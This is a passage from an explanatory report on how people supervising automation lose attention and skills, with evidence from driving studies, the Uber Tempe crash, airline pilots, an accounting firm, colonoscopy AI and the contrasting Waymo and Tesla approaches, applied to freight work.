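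People whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the machine's reliability varied. This doesn't necessarily contradict the half-hour limit, because each session lasted only 30 minutes and the researchers needed fairly frequent failures to have enough to count. A safety driver may wait weeks for a serious failure. The finding still matters for planners and dispatchers, who usually check software between answering calls and chasing late deliveries.

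Neglecting a reliable system can also be a sensible use of time. Suppose a planner costs €50 an hour and takes two minutes to check an order properly, so each check costs about €1.67. If one order in 1,000 is wrong and a wrong order costs €500, a check saves at most €0.50 on average, so the planner is right to skim. Skimming is a serious mistake if a wrong order costs €50,000, because a check then saves up to €50 on average. A planner who has learned to skim on small orders may go on skimming when a large one appears.

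### How more automation affects recovery

A company that automates in steps needs to know whether each increase in the degree of automation (DOA) makes people worse at stepping in. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that three of them co-wrote. The lumberjack effect is their name for a trade-off in which more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse, as a taller tree falls farther.

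The meta-analysis covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked them again by the results, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. A rank correlation of +1 means the two rankings agree completely, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows the average correlation across experiments.

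| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing the current state of the system and its surroundings, and what is likely to happen next. Automation reduced it less consistently than it improved routine work. With more automation, awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two. These correlations measure how regularly results moved in one direction, but not by how much, so −0.34 could reflect either a small delay or a disaster in every experiment.

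The researchers then looked at six experiments in which the lower degree of automation helped people analyse information and the higher degree chose an action for them. The trade-off was much stronger there. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the one with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Their explanation is that people who must choose an action have to understand the situation, which helps them when the machine fails. Someone who receives a ready-made choice can do the job without that understanding.

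In the water order, the line falls between the system only forecasting sales of 60 cases a day and the system proposing to buy 420. This comes before the move from approval to veto, so a planner who approves every proposal may have lost track of the stock long before the company lets orders go out unapproved.

The −0.90 figure should be read with caution because the published correlations imply that it comes from only two of the six experiments. Members of the meta-analysis team ran both. A threshold is plausible, but the researchers said they proposed it after seeing the data, so it is more useful for deciding what to test next than for deciding where a company should stop automating.

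### A challenge from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the trade-off applies to skilled people in complex jobs. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. One of those four tested military staff on work outside their speciality. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after the automation failed, and it found no effect.

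They then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant's control room, with different degrees of help from a computerised system that guided them through the steps. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The expected effects on workload and handling failures did not appear.

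Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested how crews handled a fault in the plant, not a failure of the automation. A valve did not close, while the computerised procedures kept working. More help from a working system could well make crews better at dealing with a broken valve. A proper test would have made the procedures unavailable or had them give wrong advice. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and its eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference.

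They also objected to the measure of awareness because it asked operators how important various plant readings were, and an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. When Jamieson and Skraaning asked the crews directly about losing touch with the process, the answers followed the lumberjack pattern.

The reply is convincing about that experiment, but it does not answer the complaint about students. Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from real work settings is ambiguous and leave the question open. In a later simulation of air traffic control, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found part of the predicted effect. People with a lower degree of automation were faster to resolve aircraft conflicts that the automation had missed.

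The dispute depends on the difference between failures of the automation itself and failures in the world it manages. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, such as a truck that fails to recognise a stopped vehicle or an ordering system that reads "cases" as "pallets". Burst tyres, closed roads and flooded warehouses are failures in the world, and good software should help people deal with them. A company that tests its staff only on breakdowns and bad weather could conclude that automation had made them better at emergencies, and still find them unprepared for a mistake by the software.

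### A better machine with the same result

Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions and gets one in 1,000 wrong, or 100 in all. If the person checking it catches 95% of the errors, five reach customers. An improved version makes one error in 10,000, or ten in all, but the person has come to trust it and catches only half. Five errors still reach customers, even though the software makes one-tenth as many.

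The number of uncaught errors is the machine's error rate times the share that the person misses. The table shows this number for the improved software at different levels of attention, compared with five for the old version.

| Share of errors the person catches | Uncaught errors per 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 0% | 10 |

The outcome gets worse only if the person now catches fewer than half of the errors. If the person was already missing more than one error in ten, the outcome cannot get worse, because more than ten errors were getting through before and the improved system makes only ten. Complacency can therefore cancel a tenfold improvement only where the human check used to be very good, which makes it a greater danger for well-run operations than for those where nobody was checking carefully.

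These numbers are invented, and no experiment has established how fast a person's catch rate falls as a machine improves. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes the direction of the effect as the automation conundrum, in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

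A company would have trouble noticing this. A planner who reviews 200 decisions a day would take about two working years to review 100,000. There would be an error to find every five days with the old software, but only every ten weeks with the new version. If the planner caught five of the new version's ten errors over those two years, the company could say only that the true catch rate was probably between about 19% and 81%.

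The ordinary records would also be misleading. The number of errors the planner catches would fall from 95 to five, which would look like a large improvement in the software, but part of the drop would come from the planner's inattention. A trucking company has the same problem when it counts how often its safety drivers take over. Fewer takeovers may mean that the truck drives better or that the drivers have stopped noticing its mistakes. Engineers can tell the two apart only by reviewing recordings of trips on which nobody intervened.

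### Drivers who look away

The largest body of evidence about people supervising a machine on the road comes from cars with SAE Level 2 systems. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared Level 2 with ordinary driving. Nineteen took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

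They expressed each difference in standard deviations so that studies with different measures could be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Drivers looked away from the road and other relevant areas more when the system was on, a difference of 0.51 standard deviations. This held both on real roads and in simulators, and tests showed no sign that journals had favoured studies with striking results.

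Mental workload barely changed, with a difference of 0.04 that is indistinguishable from zero. Supervising the car was apparently no easier than driving it, yet people still looked elsewhere. Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look for other things to do to bring their workload back up to a comfortable level, as people do when they pick up a phone at a red light. If they are right, equal workload is misleading, because some of the effort goes into things other than the road.

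The evidence on side tasks, such as texting or using a screen, is weaker. Drivers did more of them with the system on. The overall difference was 0.28, but most of it came from three simulator samples. On real roads the difference was 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance. In many of the studies an experimenter sat in the car, which probably discouraged people from using their phones.

Some individual studies suggest that habits change with time. In one, ten motorists used a Level 2 car for four weeks, and they handled their phones more with the system on than off, but only in the later part of the study. In two others, drivers who already had experience with such systems spent more time on side tasks while the system drove. A short trial with new users could therefore miss much of the problem. Some studies found that drivers' responses to test signals slowed more over a long drive with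 the system on, while others found the reverse.

None of these results measure crashes. A half-second glance at a mirror-like sign and five seconds spent reading a message both count as looking away, but at 65 miles an hour a driver covers about 145 metres in those five seconds without seeing the road. The size of the effect on where drivers looked also varied between studies by more than chance would explain.

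The participants were also mostly volunteers who had answered advertisements online or at universities. Truck safety drivers are paid professionals whose employers can review recordings and dismiss anyone who uses a phone, which should help keep them attentive. But most of the experimental drives lasted three hours or less, while a safety driver may legally spend up to 11 hours at the wheel, often on the same highway as the day before. It would be unsafe to assume that professionalism makes up for the extra hours.

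### The crash in Tempe

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that supervision can fail even when it is someone's whole job. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the test car was driving itself when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019. The safety driver pleaded guilty over the crash.

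The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away and travelling at roughly 40 miles an hour. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in that situation and relied on the safety driver to act. The system sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help.

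The safety driver was looking down at a phone for most of those last seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or taken effective steps against it. Uber had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the video recordings of its safety drivers.

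Bainbridge had described this arrangement 35 years earlier. The driver had to watch for a rare event, had no alarm early enough to help, and was the only defence when it came. Using a phone at the wheel was still a choice, and many safety drivers presumably never do it. One crash cannot show how common such lapses are, but this one shows that a company can design a system that relies on a human backup and then fail to check whether that person is paying attention.

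### Who has to notice

Freight workers who stand by while machines run face different versions of this problem, depending on how they learn that something is wrong. The comparison below is inferred from experiments on cars, flight tasks and power plants, none of which measured freight workers on the job.

Safety drivers are the most exposed to this problem, because they must spot the system's mistake unprompted and respond within seconds. It matters much less for an observer in a truck like Aurora's Peterbilts, because nobody relies on the observer to catch mistakes. A company that calls someone an observer but counts on them to grab the wheel is relying on human supervision, with its weaknesses, without admitting it.

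A remote assistant doesn't need to watch a screen for trouble, because the truck sends an alert when it needs help. But when the alert arrives, the assistant knows nothing about the truck's last few hours and may have been helping a different truck on another highway a minute earlier. That is tolerable if the truck has already stopped somewhere safe, but risky if it needs an answer while moving. The arrangement also doesn't help when a truck fails to detect its own error, because it sends no alert.

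Staff in the control room of an automated warehouse or container terminal also depend mostly on alarms. Having plenty to do keeps them alert, but the 1993 experiment suggests that a busy person is less likely to notice a fault that sets off no alarm. However, Bainbridge warned that adding too many flashing lights confuses operators. If 40 robots stop at once after a network fault, the screen may show 40 separate alarms and no explanation.

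Planners have the most time, since correcting a bad order can often wait until the next morning. They also have the most decisions to check and the least reason to suspect any one of them. Their errors usually cost little, so a company can tolerate some complacency in planning that it could not tolerate in a truck. It still has to identify the few orders expensive enough to deserve a careful reading and show them to the planner separately from the hundreds of others.

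## How unused skills fade

A planner who spots a wrong order in time still has to know the right one. Skill fade, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, makes planners less likely to know it the longer software does the ordering. Skill fade differs from losing track of what a machine is doing, a distinction that *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) traces to Endsley and Kiris (1995). A dispatcher who has lost track of the trucks can catch up in minutes by reading the screen, but one who can no longer plan routes may need months of practice.

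### Forgetting, never learning and losing the method

In the bottled-water warehouse, a planner who worked out orders by hand for 15 years may forget part of the job after five years of automatic ordering. The planner may remember the formula but lose the feel for how much a heatwave adds to sales. A planner hired after the software arrived never developed it. Researchers call this never-skilling, and *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites evidence of such effects from medical training and software work.

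The company can also lose the method itself. Suppose a former manager set the software to round every order up to a full pallet and to add extra stock before Easter. If nobody wrote this down, the warehouse depends on rules that none of its staff can state.

These losses happen at different speeds. Experts start to forget when they stop practicing. The harm from never training newcomers stays hidden until the experienced staff retire, so a trial of a few months with experienced workers cannot detect it. A company can lose its method in a day if the only person who knew it resigns.

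Skill fade is a problem when a company still counts on a person to do the work if the machine stops. Some skills can fade with little harm. Airlines, for example, lost little when their crews could no longer send Morse code.

### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, almost three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along its route. Most had never flown to Memphis, the airport in the test. A second pilot, who worked for the researchers, did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

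The pilots flew part of the route on autopilot. They also flew by hand, both with the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and with only the basic instruments. The table gives the share of attempts with an error large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

| Task | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand with basic instruments |
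|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: descent path | Not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | Not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Abandoned landing: speed | Not tested | 6% | 38% |

None of the differences on arrival or approach was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that some of the speed errors came from pilots misunderstanding how the automatic throttle behaves without the autopilot. The pilots did much worse at holding speed after abandoning a landing, when a lot happens quickly. The paper's table lists the 38% under basic instruments, as this report does, but its text attributes the higher rate to flying with the flight director.

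Casner and colleagues concluded that the 16 pilots' hand control was mostly intact, even though only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The pilots did worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, which all 16 had learned to do and none still practised. They remembered how to work the equipment; only one had trouble tuning a beacon and one had trouble reaching it. But four set the wrong course for the final approach, seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made no such error.

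The researchers also made instruments fail, after switching off the system that would normally alert the crew.

| Faulty instrument | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

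Almost everyone noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument even when a working one was in view on the other side of the cockpit.

### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when they steered by the flight director and 7% when they used only the basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often when the airspeed readings failed (correlation 0.76).

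Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow the computer's work and lose them if they let their minds drift. The correlation fits that explanation, but it could also arise simply because people who concentrate poorly in a simulator make more mistakes there, whatever has happened to their skills. The estimate is also imprecise, since with 16 pilots a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8.

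The experiment cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody tested them before they began to use automation. Some may never have been good at navigating by beacon. The experiment also had no comparison group of similar pilots who flew without automation. A group of 16 is too small to reveal modest differences in hand flying, so "mostly intact" means the researchers found no large loss.

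According to Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand control held up well, while their memory for procedures and awareness of the aircraft's position deteriorated significantly. But these pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot on an automated aircraft still watches another pilot or the autopilot fly every week.

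Manual skills can also fade without practice. Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that airline pilots who had flown more by hand in the preceding weeks held their airspeed more accurately. Practice may not fully explain this, because the pilots who practised most may also have been the keenest. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) also linked heavy use of automation to weaker manual flying.

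### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic a little over four minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard.

France's accident investigators found in their 2012 final report that neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there. They also listed problems that had little to do with skill. The tubes were a known weak point, the captain was resting when the trouble began, and the two copilots coordinated poorly. The stall warning was misleading because it fell silent when the measured speed became very low and sounded again when the nose came down.

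The copilots' lack of training suggests that they had never learned this skill, although people often cite the accident as an example of pilots losing their skills to automation. More ordinary hand flying might not have helped much, since pilots rarely fly airliners by hand at cruising height.

Casner and colleagues based their airspeed test on the same kind of fault. Fifteen of their 16 pilots set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times. Fourteen correctly responded by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust.

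In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) counts 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which airliners went out of control in flight. In 41 of them, investigators cited weak manual flying, slow recognition of the problem or wrong control inputs. These cases show that handling matters, but not that the pilots' skills had declined.

### An accounting firm after its software

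Office workers can lose skills in the same way, as Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. They studied a northern European accounting firm, interviewing 16 people between 2016 and 2020, some several times. Most worked at the firm, and the others were from the software supplier and an industry association.

The software handled fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. An accountant must record how much value these lose each year, and in the firm's country the figure for the accounts often differs from the figure for tax, so somebody has to track the difference over many years. From 2008 the software did all this and produced a finished tax form. It was very reliable, and the accountants gradually stopped checking its results. It could also explain its calculations, but they rarely looked at the explanations.

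In 2015 managers replaced the fixed-asset software and the main accounting system with a single new system that had no special functions for fixed assets. Some months later the tax agency and clients began to ask why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the gaps between the accounting and tax figures. One accountant said, "We kind of didn't even know" that the old software had been doing this. Consultants from the supplier had to trace the missing amounts.

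All three kinds of loss happened at this firm. An accountant with long experience of fixed assets was no longer sure how to do the work. Two colleagues who joined around the time the software arrived had never learned the finer points of that work, though they were legally responsible for clients' records. The firm had also relied on one employee to keep up with the rules and teach the others, and that person left soon after the managers' decision.

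The evidence comes from one firm and from people's memories, and nobody measured the accountants' skills before or after. Part of the trouble was a badly planned change of software, which might have caused errors even among well-practised staff. The case is therefore better evidence that an organisation can lose a method than that individuals forget one.

A freight company is also more likely to change its planning software than to lose it altogether. If the new ordering system doesn't round orders up to full pallets, the warehouse may not find out until half-empty trucks arrive.

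How the remaining knowledge is spread among workers also matters. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who copy their more successful peers. In the model, a group's ability to go back to working without AI depends on the skill of people who never adopted it or did so recently, and average skill predicts this ability poorly. For example, ten planners who each remember half of the method might be unable to run a warehouse without AI, but a group with the same average, in which five know all of it and five know none, could probably manage.

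### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence about AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

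The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before, and in 22.4% of 648 after. The estimated drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But the patients changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but people from a waiting list may differ in other ways.

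After the AI system was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The doctors may have become worse, with the AI making up about half of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower both figures. The study's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the data do not include how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how much they found.

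Even if the drop is real, it may not be skill fade. These doctors had practised for almost 28 years on average, so it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to complacency. In a published response with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably does one part. They consider this harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say the study was meant to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials.

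A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is a rougher measure than the Polish study's because it needs no laboratory test.

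| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. If the effect exists only while people switch back and forth, that would again suggest a change of habit rather than a forgotten skill. But the trial does not rule out a loss, since its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may not have relied on it enough for their skills to fade.

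The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept their skills, though several did very few examinations in the last phase and all had gained more general experience by then. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) had a similar result in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors. Those who trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies.

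One possible reason is that this kind of AI marks a spot while the trainee is looking at it, so the trainee learns from each mark. A new planner learns much less from software that only gives an order quantity, such as 420 cases.

### What this suggests for freight jobs

These studies tested pilots, doctors and accountants, so applying their findings to freight workers is an inference. Few studies in any field measure people losing skills they already had. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* notes that studies of earlier technologies more often measured how people learn or perform while using them.

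If logistics workers follow the same pattern as pilots, their practised movements should last and their judgement should fade sooner. The table lists predictions based on this pattern that companies could test.

| Worker | Likely to last | Likely to fade |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | Steering and braking | Judging when a road is too icy to continue |
| Ship's officer | Steering the ship | Fixing its position from radar and landmarks if satellite navigation fails |
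| Dispatcher | Reading a map and a timetable | Replanning many trucks at once after a road closes |
| Stock planner | The ordering formula | Knowing which suppliers run short before a holiday |

The stock planner's knowledge can also go out of date even if the planner forgets nothing. Suppliers change, just as the accountants' tax rules did, and a planner who no longer calls suppliers doesn't hear about the changes.

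People who ride along in a self-driving truck to take over in a storm, as on some of Aurora's early trips, do little routine driving in it but must drive it in the conditions that need the most judgement. Driving a car every day may keep them used to traffic but is poor practice for handling a loaded tractor-trailer on a wet road. An operator could reduce the risk by having them wait out storms or by giving them regular driving shifts.

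The effect on newcomers may be slower. If automated trucks take over the easy highway miles, new drivers will start on city streets and loading docks, without the long, uneventful trips on which earlier drivers got used to a heavy vehicle.

### Does practice help?

According to Leonidov, the European aviation regulator advised airlines in 2013 to include manual flying in every pilot's recurrent training, and in 2017 its American counterpart recommended encouraging pilots to disconnect the autopilot when it was safe. Both recommendations were based on experience and accidents, not trials.

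Casner and colleagues found that the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument faults in their regular training handled the study's three faults no better than the nine who did not. The groups were too small to reveal a modest benefit. The researchers also suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which teaches pilots to handle those failures but not to work out a strange one. A warehouse that rehearses the same power cut every year may have the same problem.

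Practice in a simulator can maintain skill in a well-defined procedure. Boet and colleagues reported in 2011 that doctors kept a complex procedural skill for at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary computer-based simulators may be enough to maintain skills such as navigation. A dispatcher could likewise practise on last winter's road closures with the planning software switched off.

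It is harder to say how often people should practise. Leonidov uses a forgetting curve:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

R(0) is the person's skill at the start, R(t) is what remains after t months without practice, and λ sets how fast it fades. If a skill drops by 30% in four months, λ is about 0.09, and the person falls to 80% of the starting level after two and a half months. If it drops by only 10% in four months, the fall to 80% takes eight and a half months. Leonidov attributes the 30% figure to Casner and colleagues, but they did not measure any decline over time, so a practice schedule based on that figure is a guess.

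Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well people do with and without it. Nobody had tested this for colonoscopy when they suggested it, and patients examined with the AI off lose whatever benefit it gives. This drawback is much smaller in stock planning, because a planner can work out some of Monday's orders before seeing the software's answers, and the warehouse can still send the better ones.

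The accountants did regain their skills. They worked through old client records to see how the software had reached its figures, studied the tax rules, solved example cases in workshops and wrote manuals. The firm also made outside training compulsory, which it had only encouraged before. By mid-2017, about two years after the software was removed, their skills were clearly improving. No comparison shows which of these steps helped, but the firm could take them only because it still had the old records and some experienced staff.

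A company can find out whether its staff are losing skills by testing them before and after the handover. Nobody tested the pilots or the accountants beforehand. The company could plant errors in sample orders and count how many the planners catch without help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, it would need about 200 planted errors before the handover and 200 afterwards. At 20 errors a week across the whole planning team, each round of testing would take ten weeks.

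## Whether to keep a person as backup, and how

People who watch a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention, and those who leave a job to it for years may forget how to do it. A company can try to make the person a better backup, or build a system that doesn't need one. In the 2010s, Google chose to develop cars that wouldn't need a driver as backup, while Tesla sold driver-assistance systems that relied on the driver to take over.

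### Google's commuters

In the autumn of 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute, according to the company's own account, *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (Waymo, 2015). The volunteers signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew that cameras were filming them.

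One volunteer testing Google's autopilot feature turned around at 65 miles an hour to look for a laptop on the back seat. Others put on makeup, fiddled with their phones or napped, according to *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017). John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that a couple of days after the napping incident, the company gave up on features that need a driver to take over. He later argued that a better driver-assistance system makes the problem worse because people trust it too much, Business Insider reports.

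Google's test was not an experiment, and the company did not say how many volunteers misbehaved or how often the same people used their phones in ordinary cars. Google also had another reason to prefer full automation, which was to carry people who cannot drive. But the volunteers had promised their employer to pay attention and were on camera, so ordinary customers would probably have done no better.

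Waymo still uses human supervisors, but they are trained staff who sit behind the wheel during tests. The public rides only in driverless cars.

### Tesla's customers

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended selling partial automation with the driver as backup. Tesla was already doing this with Autopilot, a Level 2 system that customers had to supervise. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) argued that partial automation was already much safer than a person driving alone "when used correctly", so it would be wrong to delay it for fear of bad press or lawsuits. He also expected the cars to improve as they gathered experience. He thought regulators worldwide would want about 6 billion miles of driving before approving true self-driving, which would take about five and a half years at the 3 million miles a day that Tesla's cars were then covering.

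The data were too limited to support the safety claim. Musk compared the national average of one death per 89 million miles with Autopilot's total mileage, which would soon reach twice that distance. Even 178 million miles without a death would show only that Autopilot's death rate was below about 1.7 per 100 million miles, not that it was below the national rate of 1.1. The words "when used correctly" also excluded the behaviour that Google had filmed.

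By the third quarter of 2026, 1.74 million customers were paying for Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which still required them to watch the road. The Dutch vehicle authority had approved it as driver assistance in April 2026, after more than 18 months of tests. That same month, Musk said customers would probably get an unsupervised version by the end of the year. In October, Tesla's head of AI software expected the first customer cars to join its driverless taxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027, according to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026).

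Tesla took a path much closer to Waymo's when it began selling taxi rides. It opened the service in Austin in June 2025 in an area of roughly 20 square miles, with employees aboard as monitors, and later removed them from some cars. By December 2026 the area had grown to 690 square miles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). Every Tesla taxi in California still has a safety driver, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). Tesla still needed a period with its own employees in the cars, even though its customers had driven far more miles with its software than Waymo's staff had with Waymo's.

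Tesla's driverless mileage is hard to judge. The company reported just over one million unsupervised miles in early September 2026 (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that total includes supervised trips (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

### Closed freeways

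In autumn 2026, cars from both companies drove into closed stretches of California freeway. On 13 October, a Tesla passed cones and flares on Interstate 80 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly told investigators he was asleep with FSD on, but they have not confirmed that FSD was on.

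Three Waymo taxis entered a construction closure on Route 101, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. No one was hurt. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other cities and went back to testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

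An attentive driver in any of these cars would probably have stopped at the cones. Waymo had no driver aboard, and Tesla's driver was apparently asleep. Supervision by customers helps only while they are attentive, and Tesla cannot choose, train or dismiss its customers.

Federal regulators have also questioned whether both companies' fixes worked. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. Four months later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began reviewing the fix after crashes in cars that already had it. In March 2026 the agency stepped up a separate investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars, into whether FSD detects when its cameras cannot see well. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. NHTSA is now investigating whether that recall worked,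 since most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

These findings do not show which company's cars are safer. Waymo's crash figures cover a system driving alone, and Waymo estimates that it has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Crash figures for customers' Teslas include the driver's mistakes as well as the system's. In one fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

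For freight, the better argument for Waymo's route is that a trucking company can control its supervisors. It has a few hundred at most, all employees, and can train them, film them and limit their shifts. It would lose that control if it sold partly automated trucks to thousands of owner-drivers.

### Ten seconds' notice

Under the United Nations rule for Level 3 systems on motorways, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver has not responded by then, the car may start to stop by itself.

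A truck at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second. The last column adds the roughly 130 metres that a loaded truck needs to stop if it brakes firmly.

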